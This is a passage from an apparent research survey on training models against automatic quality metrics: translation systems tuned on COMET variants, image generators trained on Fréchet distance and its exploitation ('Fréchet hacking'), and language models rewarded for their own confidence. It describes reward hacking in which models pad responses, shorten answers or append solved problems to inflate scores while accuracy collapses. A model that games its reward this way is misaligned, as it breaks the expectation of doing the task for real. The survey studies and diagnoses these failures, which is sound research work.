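| 3B, trained on CometKiwi and BLEU | 34.3 | −3.50 | 72.0 |
| 7B, one sample | 35.2 | −3.10 | 73.6 |
| 7B, best of eight | 35.8 | −2.52 | 77.0 |
| 7B, trained on CometKiwi | 27.8 | −2.43 | 78.0 |

Training on CometKiwi alone made the smaller model worse on every metric shown. The larger model is harder to judge because its scores on learned metrics improved while BLEU fell by seven points, and nobody collected human ratings of it. Selecting from the original model's outputs achieved nearly the same scores on the learned metrics with no drop in BLEU. Adding BLEU to the reward also prevented the drop, but BLEU could then no longer serve as a held-out check.

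Training on a quality metric can help when the optimisation is well controlled. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2025) used a quality-estimation model in place of human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed that the translations improved.

*Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) leaves open whether its translator improved. The translator is trained on COMET and language-model judges, and it scores lower on BLEU than systems trained on reference translations. The paper argues that BLEU undervalues good paraphrases, and it gives most weight to COMET and language-model judges. BLEU does undervalue them, but COMET is part of the reward and would probably have risen even if the translations had not improved.

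*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a reward that gives equal weight to CometKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning across languages. LaBSE is meant to discourage fluent but unfaithful output. The two scores correlated at only 0.53, which suggests that each adds information. But that correlation was measured on translations made before training, so the two could still share errors on the outputs that training favours.

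### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The WMT competitions rank many of the same systems using both automatic metrics and human evaluation. In 2024, Tower with COMET-based selection came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs that Pombal and colleagues examined, but human evaluators did not confirm this ranking.

A larger discrepancy followed in 2025. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter translator trained with a reward that combined xCOMET, a language-model judge and a measure of correct terminology. The team also used CometKiwi to filter training data. Late in training the outputs became repetitive, so the team added a penalty for repetition. It announced first place in 30 of 31 language pairs, based on WMT25's automatic ranking. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation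 Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs.

The automatic ranking combined five scores, and Hunyuan's development had used close variants of four of them: another size of xCOMET, another size of CometKiwi, and two language-model judges with a similar prompt. Only MetricX had no direct counterpart. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional translators, linguists and other bilingual annotators then evaluated 16 language pairs. The table shows six pairs in which Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had come first in the automatic ranking. The ranks include the human reference translations, and a range means that the statistical tests could not determine the exact rank.

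| From English into | Human rank | Human score (of 100) | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The system was still a good translator in most languages. In 10 language pairs, it was the best entry in the category for open models of at most 20 billion parameters. But the automatic ranking overstated its quality and was badly wrong for Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that metrics would probably miss without information about the intended language.

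Tencent did not enter a version without metric-based training, so the cause of the gap remains uncertain. Cohere's Command A model allows a closer comparison, because annotators rated both the general model and a competition version that used preference tuning and minimum Bayes risk decoding. They rated both versions in seven language pairs, excluding Maasai, where almost all output was unusable. The automatic ranking favoured the competition version in all seven, but people rated it higher in only five. Its human score was 82.6 for English to Czech, against 76.4 for the general model. For Egyptian Arabic, it scored 34.6 and the general model scored 74.0. The two versions also received different prompts, so tuning may not explain all of these differences.

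Human ratings can also be unreliable. On texts that all annotators rated, the correlation between pairs of annotators was only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese, although the annotators' ratings in Egyptian Arabic correlated at 0.96. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found that different evaluation protocols rank the same systems differently. Small gaps, like the one in Chinese, therefore deserve little weight.

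## Image generators trained directly on Fréchet distance

Fréchet distance, the standard metric for image generators, compares a large collection of generated images with a large collection of real ones, while speech and translation metrics score one output at a time. Researchers long used it almost only for evaluation because training on it seemed impractical. A workable training method appeared in 2026, and it generally improved the images but also made Fréchet distance a worse measure of their quality.

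### How the distance works

The calculation starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The features of the real images form one cloud of points, and those of the generated images form another. Fréchet distance reduces each cloud to its mean μ and its covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. It is then

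FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where 1 stands for the real images, 2 for the generated ones, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures the gap between the centres of the clouds, and the second measures the difference in their spread. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated one has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Lower is better.

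The best-known version is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. Its encoder is Inception-v3, an older image classifier that gives 2,048 features per image. Researchers usually calculate FID from 50,000 generated images.

The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, so very different distributions can have a distance of zero. A coin flip that gives −1 or +1 has the same mean (0) and variance (1) as the standard normal distribution. The distance between them is therefore zero, although the coin never gives a value near 0, where normal values are most common. In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that at most two points per feature are enough to match the mean and covariance of any distribution exactly. For Inception, about 4,100 well-chosen points could replace the features of every real image and still give an FID of zero. They also used this weakness to lower FID without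 visibly changing the images.

Their own metric sorts the values of both clouds along many random directions and compares the sorted lists, so it reflects the whole shape of each cloud. The squared distance between the coin flip and the normal distribution is about 0.40 by this metric.

Fréchet distance also depends on the encoder, because differences between images that don't affect the features can't affect the distance. Even with a good encoder, it measures how closely a collection of images resembles the reference collection, not how good each image is. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) shows this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by removing noise over many steps. More steps improved the images according to ImageReward, a learned predictor of human preferences, but their FID against COCO photographs got worse. About two thirds of the increase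 in FID came from a single direction in feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object. COCO has many cluttered scenes, and the extra steps made the generated images simpler. The model had not been trained on FID, so optimising for FID did not cause the mismatch.

### From metric to loss

Every term in the Fréchet distance formula is differentiable, so in principle the distance can serve as a loss. But it needs many more images than a training batch provides. Estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 features well takes far more than 2,048 images, and a batch typically has 64 to 1,024. Calculating gradients through 50,000 images at every step would take too much compute.

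Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this with FD-loss, which uses many images to estimate the distance but only the current batch to calculate gradients. One version keeps a queue of features from recently generated images, adds each new batch and drops the oldest. The other keeps running averages. At each step, the new average is 99.9% of the old one plus 0.1% of the current batch's value, and training treats the old part as a constant. The real images enter only through a mean and covariance calculated once in advance.

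They tested the method mainly on pMF-B, a generator with 118 million parameters that produces an image in a single step. It had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and they trained it further on FID alone. When they estimated the distance using only the current batch of 1,024 images, FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84. It fell to 0.89 with a queue of 50,000 and to 0.81 with running averages.

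An FID of 0.81 is lower than the 1.68 that ImageNet's 50,000 real validation images score against the training images, the usual reference set. Several generators trained without FID as a loss had also scored below 1.68, perhaps partly because researchers had spent years choosing designs and settings by FID, which is a slower way of optimising for it.

Some of the improvement was probably real. In a longer run on the same model, recall (the share of real images that resemble generated ones) rose from 0.52 to 0.67, while precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Real validation images score 0.66 on recall and 0.75 on precision, so training seems to have increased the variety of the generated images to about that of real photographs.

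### One encoder's score checked against others

To find out how much of the gain was specific to Inception, Yang and colleagues calculated Fréchet distance with six encoders. Raw distances differ greatly between encoders, so they divided each by the distance for the real validation images. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training images as the validation images are. The multi-encoder ratio is the average of the six ratios.

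The table shows the ratios for pMF-B after training on different encoders. ConvNeXt is a newer image classifier, DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without labels, and SigLIP and CLIP learned from images with text. None of the pMF-B versions in the table were trained on CLIP.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
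| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

For each encoder, the model trained on that encoder alone had the lowest ratio. Training on Inception cut the Inception ratio by about three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. The ratios for all five other encoders improved somewhat, so the model had not merely exploited Inception.

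FID would have been a misleading way to choose among these models. Training on SigLIP alone worsened FID from 3.31 to 7.71 but improved the CLIP ratio, cutting it by more than half. Yang and colleagues also found that models trained on the newer encoders produced images with better object structure than the model with the lowest FID did.

The average also needs care, because it includes the encoders used in training and because SigLIP and CLIP account for about two thirds of its starting value. For the model trained on three encoders, a cleaner check is the average over the other three (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP), which fell from 11.8 to 5.1. Most of that model's improvement therefore carried over to encoders it was not trained on.

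Inception training gave a worse result on JiT-B, a generator that normally builds an image in 50 steps but that Yang and colleagues trained to use only one. FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76, but the multi-encoder ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The same happened with the two larger JiT models.

This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of training, because the starting figures come from the 50-step version. When run in one step without further training, the middle-sized JiT model had an FID of 292 and a ratio of 215, so Inception training turned a useless one-step generator into a working one. It is fairer to compare two one-step versions of JiT-B. The version trained on Inception had a better FID than the version trained on three encoders (0.76 against 1.00), but its multi-encoder ratio was about four times as high (22.48 against 5.53).

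### What people preferred

All of these ratios are Fréchet distances, so they could share the weakness in the coin-flip example. Yang and colleagues therefore also asked 17 people to compare images. In each trial, participants saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. They cast 2,929 valid votes.

For all three families of generators in the study, people preferred the models trained on three encoders to the original models. The training visibly improved the images, even though it used gradients through the metric, the method that produced poor results with PESQ.

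People still preferred real photographs to the strongest generator tested, even though the generator had the better (lower) FID, 0.77 compared with 1.68. Fréchet distance was thus a useful loss, but FID became a worse measure of the models trained on it.

The study included no models trained on Inception alone, so the human evidence supports only the three-encoder loss. Yang and colleagues judged from their own inspection that the Inception-trained pMF-B was better than its starting point, but not necessarily better than other generators with an FID of 1.0 to 1.5. The participants also judged only fidelity, and they could tell little about how varied a generator's output was from nine images at a time.

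### Fréchet hacking

Optimisation that produces a modest gain can make images worse when it is pushed harder. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. The Inception Score, an older metric that uses the same network and is better when higher, reached 660, compared with 232 for real images. But the pictures had clear artefacts and unnatural colours, and the multi-encoder ratio rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

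Exploitation also occurred at ordinary settings when the distance estimate was poor. With a queue of 500,000 images, many stored features came from much earlier versions of the model. FID still fell to 1.22, but the multi-encoder ratio rose to 17.67, so a developer who looked only at FID would have considered the run a success.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this problem Fréchet hacking, meaning that the distance used in training keeps improving while the images, or the distances measured with other encoders, stagnate or get worse. To demonstrate it, they froze the generator pMF-B and optimised a single noise pattern, added to every image, to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was plainly visible. As with the loud click that raised PESQ, one crude change that made the output worse improved the score.

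The same thing happened in ordinary training. Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4%, while the CLIP ratio, which was not used in training, rose by 8.5%. Earlier training may well have improved both. But during this stretch, a developer using FID to decide whether to continue would have kept training while the images moved further from real ones as measured by CLIP.

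In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator using DINOv2, a newer encoder whose features capture much more of an image's content than Inception's. They also replaced Fréchet distance with a measure that compares more than means and covariances. Training on DINOv2 alone brought the generator's distance ratio from 1.81 down to 1.01, practically the value for real images. Some classes improved greatly, and a generated lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but the typewriters still had implausible keys. The problem persisted despite the richer encoder and fuller comparison, so the coin-flip weakness can't be its only cause.

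### An encoder that keeps learning

Gao and colleagues attribute Fréchet hacking to encoders that stay fixed. A fixed encoder misses the same kinds of error throughout training, and the generator has no incentive to correct them. Their remedy, AdvFD, keeps the three frozen encoders and adds a fourth that continues to learn. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The generator changes to reduce the Fréchet distance on all four encoders.
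2. The fourth encoder changes to increase the distance between the real and generated images, which makes its features more sensitive to the remaining differences.

AdvFD resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a second network that learns to tell the generator's outputs from real data. In AdvFD, however, the second network supplies features for the Fréchet formula instead of scoring each image.

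In the second step, the encoder can increase the Fréchet distance just by scaling up its features. Multiplying them all by 2 makes the distance 4 times as large but adds no information about the images. Without a constraint, this scaling could continue indefinitely.

Gao and colleagues prevent this with whitening. They subtract the mean of the real images' features and multiply the result by the inverse square root of those features' covariance. The real features then always have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Doubling all the features also doubles the standard deviation used to rescale them, so the two changes cancel. The cancellation is only approximate, because the method uses running estimates and adds a small constant for numerical stability.

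The table below shows the results for JiT-B. The last column averages the ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used as training encoders in any row.

| Training method | FID | Six encoders | Three held-out encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss on three frozen encoders | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| The same, trained for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| With a fourth encoder, frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
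| With a fourth encoder, learning but not whitened | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| FD-loss with DMD-style guidance | 1.77 | 5.90 | 6.75 |

AdvFD lowered the held-out ratio by 29%. It takes more computation per step than FD-loss, but that doesn't explain the gain, since giving FD-loss the same total training time made its results worse. The extra encoder doesn't explain it either, because adding a frozen one did not help. The longer FD-loss run may have got worse because training became unstable, rather than because it exploited the metric. Its FID also got worse, even though Inception, the encoder FID uses, was one of its training encoders.

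The last row is more favourable to a rival method than Gao and colleagues suggest. DMD turns slow generators into fast ones, and adding DMD-style guidance achieved about 70% of AdvFD's improvement on the held-out encoders. Its FID was much worse, but FID is part of the training loss here, so it deserves less weight than the held-out ratio.

The fourth encoder worked best when it started as a copy of Inception. Starting from SigLIP or MAE gave held-out ratios of about 7.4, and starting from Inception with random weights gave 7.63. Inception is easy to exploit when frozen, so this result fits the explanation that the problem comes from keeping the encoder fixed.

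The benefit also depended on the generator. On the two larger JiT models, AdvFD lowered the held-out ratio by 41% and 34%. On the largest pMF model, the ratio fell only from 2.69 to 2.50, perhaps because FD-loss had already brought it so low. Gao and colleagues seem to have chosen the adversarial term's weight for JiT by comparing these same scores, so the held-out ratio is not fully independent of tuning. But all four weights they tried beat plain FD-loss on it, so the choice of weight can't account for the whole gain. They tested only ImageNet images at one resolution. They also collected no human ratings, so the evidence that AdvFD's images look better rests on other encoders and sample pictures.

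### Matching more than one summary

Other researchers keep the encoders fixed and make the comparison harder to satisfy. Feng and colleagues train on ten encoders at once and keep adjusting each one's weight in the loss. An encoder whose distance is still large gets more weight, and one that the generator is starting to overfit gets less. On PickScore, a learned predictor of human preferences that was not part of the loss, their images scored higher than those of the previous best one-step generator in 71.2% of comparisons. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) addresses the limits of means and covariances more directly, by refining the statistical model of each encoder's features.

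Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* that FD-loss matches the generated images as a whole, not each class separately. Adding encoders does not fix this. If a generator drew cats when asked for dogs and dogs when asked for cats, in equal numbers, the distance would not change. FD-loss starts from generators that already follow their class labels, so such an extreme failure is unlikely, but nothing in the loss prevents a gradual drift. For text-prompted generators, Feng and colleagues join each image's features to those of its caption and match the pairs. When they matched the images alone, the outputs followed the prompts less closely and were no better in quality.

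Fréchet distance can also measure drift if the reference images come from a pretrained generator. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses it as one of its penalties.

Models trained on Fréchet distance are hard to compare fairly with models that are not. When Park and colleagues trained their generator on features from SigLIP, Inception and MAE instead of their usual encoders, its average ratio over five encoders fell from 11.23 to 6.13. They warn that this is not an independent result, because three of the five encoders were now used in training. They also excluded the lowest FID reported by Yang and colleagues, 0.72, from their comparison of one-step generators because that model had trained on FID directly.

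## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

The speech, translation and image metrics above score a model's output from outside the model, but a language model's own confidence can also serve as a quality metric. In 2025 several research groups began to train models on it, mainly to improve mathematical reasoning without needing correct answers. The target quality is correctness, which researchers can check exactly with an answer key. Accuracy often rose at first, but in most longer runs it later fell while the confidence reward stayed high or kept rising.

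### Why confidence looks like a good metric

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The model is confident when one token has nearly all the probability. Models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, and their confident answers are more often right. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which choosing the most confident of several answers gave good results, which improved with more candidates.

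Agreement among a model's answers is another sign of its confidence. If a model attempts a problem many times, its correct attempts all end in the same answer, while its mistakes often differ, so the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. But this evidence comes from choosing among a fixed model's answers, not from training a model on its confidence.

### Three confidence rewards

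An entropy reward measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The reward is the negative of the average entropy over the response. Self-certainty instead measures how far the probabilities are from uniform, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

self-certainty = KL(uniform ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V × p(v))

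where V is the size of the vocabulary. This is also averaged over the response. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures work out as follows.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

The entropy reward has a maximum because entropy cannot fall below zero, but self-certainty grows without limit as the probabilities of the unlikely tokens approach zero.

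The majority-vote reward is based on the model's answers instead of these probabilities. The model answers the same problem several times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The most common answer is called a pseudo-label because it is used in place of the correct one.

Most of the studies below train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a group of responses to the same problem. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

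Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and a model answers it 16 times. Seven responses give 15, five give 12, and the other four each give a different wrong answer, so the pseudo-label is 15.

| Answer | Responses | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 7 | +1.13 | −0.67 |
| 12 (correct) | 5 | −0.88 | +1.48 |
| Others (wrong) | 4 | −0.88 | −0.67 |

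Majority voting makes the wrong answer more probable and penalises the correct one as much as the stray errors. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far this can go. If p is the probability of the majority answer, and training continues on a fixed pseudo-label until it reaches the optimum, the new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

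where β is the strength of a penalty that holds the model near its current version. With β = 1, the probability of answering 15 rises from 44% to 68%, then 85%, then 94% over three such rounds. The probability of the correct answer falls from 31% to 3%. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that it ends in the same place if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable. They call this sharpening: training strengthens whatever the model already preferred, whether or not it was right.

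### The gains of 2025

Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward, a method they call Intuitor. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, and the other two benchmarks test programming.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
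| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, both confidence rewards worked almost as well as training on correct answers, and self-certainty did best on code. But the LiveCodeBench gain depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. Without that penalty, the score was 8.1%, below the untrained model's.

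Part of the improvement came from learning to respond properly. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it initially produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts. Larger models improved too. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% after training on correct answers. The original settings had caused larger models to collapse almost immediately, so Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem.

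In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families with the entropy reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. A reward for correct formatting alone raised these scores to only 77.4% and 15.6%, so formatting does not explain the whole gain.

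However, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems for every benchmark except GSM8K. Because they used no correct answers in training, this is a fair test of adapting a model to a given set of problems. It does not show that the model would do better on new ones. On GSM8K, which has separate test problems, the entropy reward beat the formatting reward for only three of the six models.

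### Rise and fall

To see how long such gains last, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as or better than training on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the drift penalty and the number of responses per problem, for five confidence rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Combining the most stable choices only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data.

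The rewards failed in three ways:

- **Slow decay.** Accuracy declined gradually with self-certainty and majority voting, and neither collapsed within the first pass through the data.
- **Very short answers.** One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. The model learned to answer too briefly.
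- **Repetition.** Two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so predictable padding raises the score. Suppose a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each lowers the average to 0.13 without improving the answer.

He and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens would reduce the bias towards short answers. Zhao and colleagues had tried this with the log-probability. Without averaging, the reward shortened the responses of Qwen2.5-3B until accuracy collapsed. With averaging, it made the responses of Qwen2.5-1.5B too long and destabilised training. The entropy reward led the smaller model to print the same character whatever the prompt.

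In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, training on self-certainty kept accuracy at its peak over two passes through the data, longer than training on entropy did. But one pass took only about 59 updates at their usual batch size, so many of the early successes may have come from runs that ended before any decline in accuracy.

### Where training stayed stable

He et al. regard collapse as inevitable, but their results include an exception. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept rewarding the right responses more than 80% of the time throughout training. For the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, that figure fell almost to zero by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

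Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared models and subjects more systematically. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using 1,024 problems and three rewards: correct answers, self-certainty and majority vote. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting brought lasting gains only in mathematics and science, and only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

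Even these runs used correct answers to select problems, because Rahman and colleagues kept only those that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. That filter removes problems the model always gets wrong, so training without an answer key could go worse.

One experiment applied the majority-vote reward to Llama-3.2-3B after different kinds of earlier training, to test whether that training explains the difference between models. The standard instruction-tuned version did not improve. A version first trained on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning improved modestly, and one trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before those solutions improved much more. The same text followed by solutions without the reasoning did not help. Qwen2.5-Math's stability therefore probably comes from what it had already learned, and other model families can acquire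 that stability.

The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems, while sets of 512 or more led to exploitation. Training directly on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition was also stable and improved accuracy on a different competition as well.

They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. The trained model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. This fits the explanation, but they did not test whether limiting the drift on a large set would also prevent collapse.

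In another run, they trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels were correct, but accuracy on two separate competitions had improved. Sharpening may have made the model give its most likely answer more often on other problems, where that answer was right.

Training on individual problems gave some support for this. In 22 of 25 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already gave, right or wrong. He et al. then trained on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong responses, and the model learned to solve two others. But they had already seen that the model's confidence favoured the right responses on those two, so the experiment does not show how often such transfer happens.

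### Wrong pseudo-labels as a cause of collapse

If sharpening causes the collapse, removing the wrong pseudo-labels should prevent it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It compared training on correct answers, on majority-vote pseudo-labels, and on the same pseudo-labels with the wrong ones masked, so that those problems had no effect on training.

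With unmasked votes, accuracy rose briefly and then dropped sharply. Pseudo-label accuracy had been falling before the drop, which suggests a loop in which wrong labels make the model worse and the worse model produces more wrong labels. Masking stabilised training. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in logic puzzles and in a model from another family, Phi-4-mini. Masking helps identify the cause, but it isn't a way to train without labels because it needs the correct answers.

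Some wrong labels do more harm than others. Wang and colleagues measure the harm as the distance between the advantages computed from the pseudo-label and those computed from the correct answer. In the example of 16 responses above, this distance is 7.1, close to the maximum of 8. Correcting the wrong labels with the largest distances largely prevented collapse, whereas correcting randomly chosen ones did not prevent it.

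The paper's practical method, CARE, uses small classifiers to estimate which pseudo-labels are reliable and which errors would matter most. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems, kept the pseudo-labels for the most reliable 25% and discarded the rest. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for majority voting alone and 41.1% for training with correct answers for every problem. Obtaining correct answers for a random 20% and keeping all the other pseudo-labels gave only 32.2%, so discarding doubtful labels probably matters as much as adding correct ones.

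### Self-certainty as a loss and as a relative reward

Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of training on self-certainty. When they differentiated it directly as a loss, the score rose quickly and accuracy improved for a time, but the model then collapsed. When they used it as a relative reward in GRPO, training remained stable throughout the experiment.

A direct gradient can raise self-certainty at every step of a response by pushing unlikely tokens towards zero probability, whatever the response's content. Self-certainty has no maximum, so it can always be raised further this way. GRPO only compares responses to the same problem, so if all of them become more certain by the same amount, their advantages do not change and the increase is not rewarded. However, training can still favour the responses with the most inflated confidence.

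The relative reward delays failure but does not prevent it. Rahman et al. and He et al. both used GRPO, and both saw self-certainty fail in longer training.

It also matters which model computes the score. When Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training began to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers at around step 100. This raised the score, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model computed the score. Similarly, with the image generators above, an encoder that kept learning was harder to exploit than a frozen one. But that encoder learned to detect the generator's errors, whereas a language model that scores itself can become more confident in its own mistakes.

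### Rewards tied to something outside the model

A model's probabilities can also score its reasoning against a known answer. *NOVER* (2025) describes a reward based on perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The model writes its reasoning, and a scoring copy then calculates the perplexity of the reference answer given that reasoning, with lower perplexity earning a higher reward. The method needs reference answers but no program to check the model's own answer, so it suits open-ended questions.

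Training on only this reward and a formatting reward failed. Some runs produced long, garbled reasoning, and others produced almost none, such as a single keyword naming the subject. The formula may encourage longer reasoning because it divides the average surprise per answer token by 1 + log(number of reasoning tokens). If the average surprise stays at 2, lengthening the reasoning from 10 to 1,000 tokens lowers the perplexity from 1.83 to 1.29, even though the answer is no more probable.

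Regularly updating the scoring copy reduced the problem. Training became stable once the reward was also higher for shorter reasoning and zero for badly formatted responses. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 47.3% across seven tasks, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training on the same reference answers.

Another option is to have the model check its own work on tasks where checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tried this with Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model's checks became less accurate around step 200, then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so the method depends on how well the model follows instructions.

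### Warning signs with and without correct answers

Developers use confidence rewards because they lack correct answers, and the most informative warning signs need those answers.

| Sign | Needs correct answers? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label accuracy | Yes | It fell to zero on 32 hard problems while accuracy elsewhere rose |
| Agreement between responses | No | It approaches 100% in stable runs too |
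| Entropy | No | It also falls when training on correct answers, though more slowly |
| Response length | No | It can also grow as reasoning improves |

The abrupt failures, such as one-line answers or endless padding, are easy to detect from response length and repetition. The slow decay under majority voting is harder to detect this way, because responses can look normal while more of them are wrong.

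He and colleagues propose choosing which model to train by how long each takes to collapse. They run majority-vote training and count the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with those that correct answers would give. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. Finding the step at which agreement falls below 1% requires correct answers, so He and colleagues' description of the test as needing none is true only of the majority-vote training.

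## KL divergence as a limit on drift from the reference model

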